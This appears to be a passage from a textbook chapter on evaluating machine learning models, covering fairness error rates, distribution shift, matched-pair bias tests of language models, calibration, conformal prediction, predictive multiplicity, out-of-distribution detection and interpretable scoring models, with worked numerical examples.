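If the developer raises the second group's false positive rate to 20% to match the first group's and leaves its false negative rate unchanged, the model raises 160 false alarms in the second group, and only half of its flags there are correct.

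Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the score rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both statements. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants. By the formula, that difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants even if the false negative rates were equal. The false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widened the gap.

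A developer can equalize the error rates by using a separate threshold for each group, but the predictive values then diverge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 raises its false positive rate to 26.9% and cuts its false negative rate from 52.6% to 26.6%, so both error rates roughly match the first group's. By the formula above, a flag is correct about 54% of the time in the second group, compared with 73% in the first.

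Which error rate matters most depends on what happens to the people the model flags. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence, false positive rates of 20% in one group and 5% in another mean that people who would not have reoffended serve on average a month and a half longer in the first group. If a flag brings extra medical care, the false negative rate matters more, because the people the model misses go without that care.

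*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends on who belongs to it. If 500 obviously healthy people joined the first group in the table and the model cleared them all, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%, although no one already in the group would get a different result. So a gap in false positive rates is a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself prove that the model treats similar people differently.

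### Shifted data

To test a model on shifted data, an evaluator collects cases from another hospital or a later year, or alters existing cases, as with the pixelated images that D'Amour and colleagues used. The evaluator then subtracts the model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the original one. The difference is harder to interpret than to calculate, because a model's accuracy can drop even if the rule it learned is still the best one available.

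Suppose a model is correct on 95% of clear cases and 60% of borderline cases at each of two hospitals. At the first hospital, 90% of cases are clear, so the model's overall accuracy is 91.5%. At the second, only 40% are clear, so its accuracy is 74%. The evaluator can check whether the mix of cases explains the drop by reweighting the second hospital's cases so that clear ones count for 90% of the total. The reweighted accuracy is 91.5%, so the mix explains the whole drop. If the reweighted accuracy had stayed low, the evaluator would have reason to think that similar-looking cases turn out differently at the second hospital, and that the model needs retraining on local data.

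Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, apply the same reasoning to groups of people. They show that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose data differ, for instance because one group has worse access to healthcare. An evaluator who insists on equal accuracy may reject a model that nobody can improve for either group, or accept one that a developer has made worse for the better-served group. They recommend reporting weighted results alongside the ordinary ones, and stating what the evaluator assumes about the causes of the difference, since the data alone aren't enough to identify those causes.

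Many lenders can test a model only on applicants they accepted, because they don't know whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a lender's past decisions depended only on information that the model also has, a model that predicts repayment as well as that information allows should also work for the refused applicants. If loan officers also relied on unrecorded impressions that were related to repayment, the model may be systematically wrong about those applicants, and testing it on past loans won't reveal this.

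### Matched pairs

Comparisons between groups or hospitals always involve different cases, but in a matched-pair test the evaluator writes two versions of the same case that differ in only one detail, such as the patient's race. Any consistent difference in the outputs must come from that detail. Language models suit this test because changing a detail only takes editing text.

*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral on 1,152 fictional case descriptions. The researchers gave every case to each model and asked for a single diagnosis. Each case began with a short description of the patient that varied by gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and whether the patient lived in a city. The cases were paired, and the clinical text after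 this description was identical within each pair. Half the cases were clear examples of anorexia and half were ambiguous.

The models diagnosed anorexia in almost every clear case, whoever the patient was, so an accuracy test on those cases would have found no difference between groups. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 25% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients (a gender-neutral term for Latino and Latina). The table gives the effects as odds ratios, adjusted for the other details. Odds are the probability of getting a diagnosis divided by the probability of not getting it, and a ratio of 1 means no difference from White patients.

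| Patient described as | Odds of depression diagnosis | Odds of anorexia diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.09 | 0.51 |
| Latine | 9.57 | 0.20 |
| Asian | 0.50 | 2.88 |

McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were "over 6 times more likely" to get a depression diagnosis. The odds were over six times as high, but the probability was only about two and a half times as high. That is still a very large effect for a few words of description. It appeared in all ten models, with odds ratios between 2.69 and 11.72.

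The results don't show which patients got the worse diagnosis, because the researchers designed the ambiguous cases to allow several defensible answers. In the example they print, the patient has lost weight after a stressful event and shows flat affect, but denies any preoccupation with food. Depression seems a reasonable diagnosis. Still, the models gave different answers to the same clinical evidence, which is already a fault in a diagnostic tool. The size of the effect may also depend on the requirement to give a single diagnosis, which prevented the models from listing alternatives. Several of the models were old or cheap, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the study did not include GPT-5 or Gemini, so evaluators should repeat the test on whichever model they plan to use.

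An earlier, much smaller study found no such difference. Ito, Kadomatsu and colleagues (2023), in *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 on 45 medical cases, then repeated them with a sentence stating the patient's race or ethnicity. GPT-4 chose the right level of urgency in 30 cases with no race stated and in 28 (62%) when the patient was Black. The difference was not statistically significant, and Ito and colleagues concluded that performance did not vary by race. However, the 95% interval around the 62% runs from 47% to 76%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias.

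Answers to matched pairs can also differ by chance. When Ito and colleagues ran the 45 cases three times without changing anything, the urgency rating was the same all three times in only 36. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often answers change by chance before attributing a change to the patient's race. McCalla and colleagues reduced this variation with a setting that makes outputs less random. When they reran some of the cases on eight of the models after slightly changing that setting, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same.

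Tests that change a word can also understate discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, note that ethnicity is complex and that few aspects of it are as easy to change as a name. A loan model might ignore an applicant's stated race but still use an address or work history shaped by past discrimination. A matched-pair test that changes only the stated race would not detect this.

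### Searching for badly served subgroups

When an evaluator chooses the groups in advance, the worst-served group may be a combination that nobody thought to check. McCalla and colleagues found that Latine men received an anorexia diagnosis in 7 of 720 ambiguous cases, compared with 99 of 720 for Latine women. In every other racial or ethnic group, men received that diagnosis more often than women, so a comparison of all men with all women would have shown the opposite of the pattern among Latine patients.

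A program can search for such groups automatically:

1. Run the model on test cases with known answers and mark each output right or wrong.
2. Look for descriptions that cover an unusually large share of the wrong outputs. The program can try every combination of recorded attributes, or train a small decision tree to predict which cases the model gets wrong.
3. Rank the resulting groups by their size and by how far their accuracy falls below the average.

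Images and free text often have no recorded attributes to group them by. A program can instead convert each case into a list of numbers and cluster cases with similar lists, but a person then has to work out what the cases in a cluster where the model performs poorly have in common.

The main problem with a search this wide is that some groups will score badly by chance. Ten yes-or-no attributes, taken one, two or three at a time, define 1,160 groups. If the model were 92% accurate for all of them, a test that wrongly flags 5% of sound groups would still flag about 58. With 100 people in each group and no overlap between groups, the worst group would typically score about 82%. Real subgroups overlap, so the exact numbers would differ, but an evaluator who reports only the worst group will nearly always report a gap.

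The simplest safeguard is to search in one half of the data and measure the suspicious groups again in the other half, where a chance finding will usually disappear. Another is to demand stronger evidence when making many comparisons. McCalla and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the expected share of false discoveries among the reported findings. It starts from each group's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the group were really no worse off. With *m* groups, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

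*k*th smallest p-value ≤ (*k*/*m*) × 5%

and reports the first *k* groups. If only one of the 1,160 groups stands out, its p-value has to be below about 0.00004.

Such a strict standard makes it easy to miss real problems in small groups. If a model is right for 24 of 30 people in one group and for 92% of people elsewhere, the p-value is about 0.03. That would be suggestive if the evaluator had chosen the group beforehand, but it falls far short of the standard after a search through 1,160 groups. The sensible response is to collect more cases from the group, since the existing data can't show whether the problem is real.

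### Missing groups, wrong labels and unknown causes

No search can find a group that the data don't record. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes research in which commercial gender classifiers performed consistently worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people, because the only outputs were male and female. *Gender Shades* used the same two categories, so it could not have detected these failures. Some groups are nearly absent even from data that researchers collected for fairness tests. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier to sort the faces in several widely used datasets into ten skin tones, and none had a significant number of people with the five darkest tones.

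The labels in the data can also be wrong for the model's purpose, yet all the measures in this section except the matched-pair comparison treat them as the truth. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a case where this assumption hid a serious problem. US health systems used a commercial model to choose patients for a program offering extra help to people with complex health needs. The model predicted each patient's healthcare costs for the coming year and used cost as a stand-in for need. Race was not among its inputs.

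Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Black and White patients with the same score had almost the same costs. At the median score, Black patients' later costs averaged $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. But at the score that automatically qualified a patient for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

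The researchers then trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. An evaluator who compared the two models by how well they predicted cost would therefore have chosen the cost model, which was less fair.

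*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* revisits this case with a method for detecting a distorted label and reports that data from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased of three candidate labels. The method still requires someone to suspect the label and record an alternative.

Finally, measuring a gap between groups doesn't show what causes it. Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs might explain their results by looking separately at the South African members of parliament, who included many people of both skin types and whose photographs were consistently good. Microsoft's system made errors in this group only on darker-skinned women, so image quality could not be the whole explanation. But the researchers could not say whether the cause was skin color itself or facial shapes and ways of presenting gender that were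 rare in the training data, and each cause would need a different fix.

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the gap they found to the label because they knew what the model had been trained to predict and could train other models for comparison. McCalla and colleagues could only send text to the models and read the answers, and they offer biased training text and biased human feedback as hypotheses.

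## Measuring whether a model knows when it may be wrong

Tests by group and under changed conditions compare a model's outputs with known answers. A doctor reading a prediction about a new patient doesn't know the answer and has only the probability that comes with the prediction. If the predictions with low probabilities are the most likely to be wrong, the doctor can check those and spend less time on the others. An evaluator can test whether this is the case before the model is released.

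### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has learned too little (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who doesn't know the word might put 50% on each answer to both questions. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but they have no way to find out how the coin will land.

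The difference between noise and lack of knowledge matters when the user can do something other than accept the prediction. More training data won't remove noise, so the user has to act on the predicted probabilities. Lack of knowledge is a reason to pass the case to a specialist or to collect more cases like it. What counts as noise depends on the model's inputs, though. If two patients have identical symptoms and only one is ill, the difference in outcome is noise to a model that receives only symptoms, but adding a blood test may remove that noise.

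| Method | What it measures | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Whether stated probabilities match how often the model is right | Both together |
| Conformal prediction | How many answers a set must include to contain the right one at a chosen rate | Both together |
| Ensemble | How far retrained copies of a model differ on one case | Part of the lack of knowledge |
| Predictive multiplicity | How many people would get a different decision from an equally accurate model | Lack of knowledge about which model to use |
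| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Whether an input differs from the training data | Lack of knowledge about new kinds of case |

A buyer can test calibration and use conformal prediction with only the model's probabilities and some labeled cases. Building an ensemble or measuring predictive multiplicity involves training more models, so a buyer usually needs the developer's help.

### Calibration

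A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p*

No finite test set contains enough predictions at every possible confidence to check this directly. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the standard approximation. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence and compute the accuracy and average confidence in each bin. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

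ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Suppose a model makes 200 predictions at two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 140 (70%) | | 0.05 |

A model that gave 70% confidence every time and got the same 140 right would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would not help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. A user with time to check 100 of the 200 predictions could check the first model's 60% group and find 40 of its 60 errors. With the second model, the user would have to pick 100 at random and would find about 30.

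A low ECE is therefore not enough, and evaluators often add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and a model can lower its score through better calibration or by better separating likely successes from likely failures. The first model, which is more useful, scores 0.205, slightly better than the second model's 0.210.

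Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right for 95% of men and 65% of women, and the two groups are equally large, the bin looks perfectly calibrated. The evaluator has to draw a separate reliability diagram for each group to see the problem.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an older five-layer network had an expected calibration error of 4.9%, compared with 16.5% for a 110-layer network. They suggest this happens because training rewards a network for putting a high probability on the right answer. Once the network gets nearly all the training cases right, raising its confidence still increases the reward, and the higher confidence carries over to new cases, where the network is often wrong. During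 one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair they tested, temperature scaling, leaves the trained network alone and changes only its last step. A network computes a raw score *z* for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by one number, the temperature *T*:

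probability of answer *k* = exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>/*T*)

The developer tries values of the temperature *T* on held-out cases and keeps the one that gives the right answers the highest likelihood. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

A single temperature can correct general overconfidence but not every pattern of errors. In the example above, if the questions have two possible answers, a temperature of 1.58 turns 90% into 80%, which is how often those predictions were right. But it also turns 60% into 56%, even though those predictions didn't need correcting. The ECE falls from 0.05 to about 0.02.

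Most of the miscalibration seems to have been general overconfidence. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A much more flexible correction, with thousands of parameters, overfitted the held-out cases and raised the error to 25.5%.

Later work has qualified both findings. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which some newer image models were both accurate and well calibrated, so accurate models aren't inevitably overconfident. It also cites a 2019 study that found models were less well calibrated after temperature scaling than researchers had reported.

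### Language models after post-training

After a language model learns to predict text, developers post-train it on example answers and human ratings to make it a useful assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which reviews studies from 2022 to 2025, reports that next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated before post-training and significantly worse afterwards. This is likely because human ratings reward answers that people like, whereas next-word prediction rewards accurate probabilities.

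Because of this, many researchers ask the model to state its confidence in words instead. Those statements also tend to be too confident, possibly because the model imitates how people express certainty. The 2026 paper attributes much of the problem to post-trained models being overconfident when they assess their own answers. It proposes a correction that can be applied when the model is used, without retraining.

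An evaluator should measure calibration on the version that users will get, because a good result before post-training is weak evidence that the assistant is well calibrated. As with a classifier, the evaluator collects answers with stated confidence, marks each one right or wrong, groups them by confidence, and compares the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The evaluator could also ask the model twice for its confidence in the same answer, presenting the answer once as the model's own and once as somebody else's, to see whether authorship changes the number. Long answers are harder to mark because one answer can contain several claims, only some of which may be true.

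### Conformal prediction

Calibration tests whether a model's probabilities are right. Conformal prediction takes the probabilities as they are, however poor, and uses them to build a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the user chooses. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version:

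1. Set aside *n* calibration cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a target of 1 − α, take as the cutoff the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For each new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

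With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% for three diagnoses gets a set containing one diagnosis, and a patient with 45%, 40% and 15% gets a set containing two.

The method comes with a guarantee:

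P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so it is between 90% and 91% in this example. The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change how probable the data are. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) states that the new case's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank among all the scores. Here, 90 of the 100 possible ranks put the score within the cutoff.

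That argument holds even if the model is bad. If its probabilities were random, the sets would still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they would include too many answers to be useful. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the sets along with the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the right answer.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. By Angelopoulos and Bates's formula, the long-run coverage from one set of 99 cases will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 cases, it is typically between 88% and 92%, and they suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes.

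### Who gets the 90%

A method with 90% coverage overall can have 92% coverage for nine tenths of people and 72% for the rest (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%). Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. They add that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual without further assumptions.

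*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that, in models predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease, coverage was above target for the majority, whose course was easy to predict, and below target for high-risk patients. The two errors canceled out in the overall figure. The same pattern appeared in a second group of patients.

If the groups are known, the evaluator can run the procedure separately for each group, and the guarantee then holds within each one. This requires enough calibration cases from every group. With a 90% target and fewer than nine calibration cases, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, so the set has to include every possible answer. The Alzheimer's study combined separate cutoffs with pooling across small groups. This restored the target coverage for most high-risk groups, but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

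### Disagreement between copies

Neither calibration nor conformal prediction separates noise from lack of knowledge. An ensemble is an attempt to do so. The developer trains several copies of a model with different random seeds, gives them all the same case and averages their probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the spread of the outcome splits into two parts:

*m*(1 − *m*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

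where *p* is one copy's probability and *m* is the average across copies. Suppose ten copies average 50% on each of two patients. For one patient every copy gives 50%, and for the other, five copies give 90% and five give 10%.

| | Total | Noise estimate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten copies give 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five give 90%, five give 10% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The average probability is the same, but only the second patient's result depends on which copy the hospital happens to use.

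An ensemble works well when its copies differ by chance because of their random seeds. With the 95% tag from the earlier example, some copies would rely on the tag and others on the lesion, so they would disagree on any scan where the two conflict, and the doctor would know to be careful. With the 98% tag, all the copies would make the same mistake, so the doctor would see no disagreement.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) demonstrates the general problem with artificial data, for which the true amount of noise was known. In one region there was almost no noise, but the true curve was hard to learn, and all the models in the ensemble got it wrong in the same way. Their disagreement therefore stayed low, and the ensemble counted the error as noise. The models also share one training set, so their disagreement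 doesn't measure how much they would have changed with a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating disagreement as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove.

Researchers also dispute whether the split between noise and disagreement is meaningful in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments in which noise estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as disagreement did, though disagreement should be better at this. Disagreement also predicted where human labelers would differ about as well as the noise estimates did. By contrast, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model with a separate component for each kind of uncertainty. Its disagreement measure rose on wrong predictions, while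 its noise measure did not. The noise measure matched differences between human labelers only when the data included several people's labels for the same case. A clean split may therefore be possible, but it seems to need data that most developers don't collect.

### Who would get a different decision

Ensembles measure disagreement about a case. Someone refused bail or a loan may have a more pointed question, which is whether another model, just as accurate, would have decided differently. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define two ways to count such people, starting from the model that the developer would normally release and the set of near-equal models around it:

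- **Ambiguity** is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of the near-equal models.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one of those models.

They illustrate this with 100 people who have two yes-or-no features, 25 people for each combination. The wrong predictions are in bold.

| | Neither feature | Second only | First only | Both | Accuracy |
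|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Model A | no | yes | yes | **yes** | 75% |
| Model B | no | yes | **no** | no | 75% |
| Model C | no | **no** | yes | no | 75% |
| Model D | **yes** | yes | yes | no | 75% |

Any two of these models differ on 50 of the 100 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Everyone would get a different prediction from at least one other model, so ambiguity is 100%.

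Marx and colleagues measured ambiguity in real data. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed that person's prediction, then checked whether its error was within one percentage point of the best model's. In eight datasets about defendants and released prisoners, between 4% and 53% of people had a prediction that at least one nearly as accurate model would reverse. In one of these datasets, which uses COMPAS records to predict rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Ambiguity can also differ by race. When the outcome was rearrest for a violent crime, ambiguity was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for White defendants.

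These rates are high partly because the models were inaccurate, with error rates of 31% to 38%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the released model's error plus the tolerance. A model with a 5% error rate and a one-point tolerance could therefore have a discrepancy of at most 11%. The measured rates also depend on how one searches for competing models. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 linear models with different settings and compared them, they found an ambiguity of only 10% in the COMPAS rearrest data. Retraining a model a few times and seeing little change therefore doesn't rule out a much larger problem.

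One response is to make no automatic decision about anyone whose prediction depends on which model is used. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which extends the two measures to risk estimates, notes that ambiguity is then the share of cases that get no automatic decision. With ambiguity at 44%, a court would have to decide nearly half its cases without the model. That might be the right outcome, and it would at least make the model's limited usefulness obvious.

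### Unfamiliar inputs

A model trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other. Developers would like it to flag the photograph as unfamiliar. Most methods flag an image either when the model's confidence is low or when its activations (the network's internal numbers) are far from those the training images produced.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither low confidence nor distance from the training data in a network's internal features measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence means that the model doesn't clearly favor one label, which can also happen with an ordinary photograph of a cat and a dog together. A model trained to tell cats from dogs could also classify an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happened to have the features that separate the two. Internal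 distance fails for a related reason, because training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't need. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the distance method distinguished dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

In the same study, when the alarm was set to let through 95% of familiar images, 14 image models also let through an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model that was 96% accurate at judging logical relations between sentences did worse, letting through more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

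The obvious repairs helped only partly:

- **Ensembles.** As the training data grow, the copies become more alike everywhere, including on inputs unlike anything in the data.
- **Larger models.** Even for the largest image model they tested, a detector trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images still left an error of over 5%.
- **Training on examples of unfamiliar images.** This improved detection on most tests, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.
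- **An "anything else" label.** It worked only when the new images resembled the examples of "anything else" in training.

*Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) agrees that uncertainty about the answer can't reveal an unfamiliar input. It proposes that developers model inputs and answers jointly, so that the system also estimates how probable the input is. But Li and colleagues had already found that some of their models of familiar images became worse at detecting unfamiliar ones as they fitted the familiar images better. They argue that an input's probability under the training data doesn't settle whether it more likely came from somewhere else. The proposal may be right about what a complete account of uncertainty would contain, but it doesn't yet give evaluators a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

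### When the data change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that new cases come from the same source as the cases used to set them up. Even a modest change in the mix of patients violates that assumption. In the earlier example, coverage was 92% for most people and 72% for a harder group. If the harder group made up half of a clinic's patients, overall coverage there would be 82%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure, and *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reproduced a similar one by changing only how common each diagnosis was.

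In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease using records from a hospital in Vellore, India, then tested them on patients from a Boston hospital.

| Range across five models | Vellore test cases | Boston patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
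| Coverage, with a 90% target | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |

The comparison is harsher than most real ones. It included only 97 Boston patients, 24% of whom had the disease, compared with 62.5% in Vellore. Seven of the 24 input features were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them in with typical Vellore values. But one model's sets gave no warning that it was failing. They contained exactly one diagnosis for every Boston patient, which a doctor would read as certainty, and 76% of those diagnoses were wrong.

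It is hard to predict which models will fail like this. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight prediction tasks from one supply-chain dataset, all of which went through the same disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77.1 in another. Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to how far coverage fell. In the tasks with the worst failures, the models became more confident as they became less accurate.

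Models that relied more heavily on their single most important feature, as measured by an interpretability method, tended to lose more coverage. Lee found a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight tasks. In each of the three tasks that lost more than 70 points of coverage, one feature accounted for between 47% and 54% of total feature importance. At least one task was a clear false alarm, with a share of 43% but almost no loss, and the relationship was much weaker for other types of model. Still, Lee computed the measure before the test period, when calibration and coverage gave little sign of trouble.

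A hospital can restore calibration and coverage by repeating the setup with its own recent labeled cases. This corrects the stated confidence but doesn't improve the model's ability to detect the disease. If the model cannot detect the disease at that hospital, the calibrated probabilities will all be close to the base rate, and the prediction sets will include both answers for most patients.

### Confident for the wrong reason

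At the hospital that supplied its data, a model that relies on the 98% tag would pass nearly every check described here. It could give 98% confidence on each scan and be right 98% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. A conformal set with a 90% target would contain one diagnosis and be right more than 90% of the time. Retrained copies would agree, and the scans would not look unfamiliar. At the second hospital, where staff attach tags at random, the same model would still give 98% confidence but be right half the time, and its ECE would be 0.48.

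Even a justified warning doesn't show why the model is uncertain. The same 60% prediction could come from a blurred scan, a rare form of the disease or a missing tag. The doctor should retake the scan if it is blurred and call a specialist if the disease may be a rare form. If the missing tag is the cause, the hospital should stop using the model.

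## Models that can be read directly and whether they cost accuracy

Some models, usually scoring systems, small decision trees and additive models, are simple enough for a person to read their rules directly. If such a model relied on the 98% tag, anyone reading its rule would see the tag there. These models work on tables in which every column means something, such as a patient's age or a defendant's number of past arrests.

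### Scoring systems and small trees

A scoring system gives points for a few facts about a person and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have made hundreds of them by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that an algorithm produced to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. Four of its five items add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and being 18 to 24 at release. The fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts a point.

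| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

To find the points, the algorithm looks for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimize

average log loss + λ × (number of features that get points)

Log loss is a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the actual outcome. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much fit to give up for a shorter list.

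A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. Rudin's main example is a rule list, which is a tree with one long branch. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses;
- anyone with more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else, Rudin's list predicts no arrest. Common tree algorithms choose whichever question helps most at each step, and Rudin warns that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. The algorithm behind her list instead minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point. Finding the list that minimizes this total can be extremely slow, but here it took less than a minute.

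### Additive models

Scoring systems and small trees treat everyone within a band alike, so a 24-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same record can get quite different risks. A generalized additive model has a whole curve for each feature and can follow gradual changes:

score = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>i<j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

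Here β<sub>0</sub> is a baseline, f<sub>i</sub> is the curve for feature *i*, and f<sub>ij</sub> is a term for a pair of features, which developers can draw as a heat map. They usually include only a few of the possible pairs. A linear model is the special case with straight lines and no pairs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is the logarithm of the odds, so

probability = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>)

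If 10% of patients die, the baseline is about −2.2. A high fever that adds 1 to the score raises a patient's risk from 10% to about 23%.

An explainable boosting machine builds these curves from many small decision trees. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a talk by one of the method's developers, outlines the procedure, which in simplified form is:

1. Start with flat curves. Train a small tree that uses only the first feature to predict the current errors, and add part of its output to that feature's curve.
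2. Do the same for each of the other features, then go round again many times. Because every tree uses one feature, all the trees for that feature add up to one curve.
3. Freeze the curves and rank the pairs of features by how well they would predict the remaining errors.
4. Keep a few of the best pairs and fit their terms in the same way.

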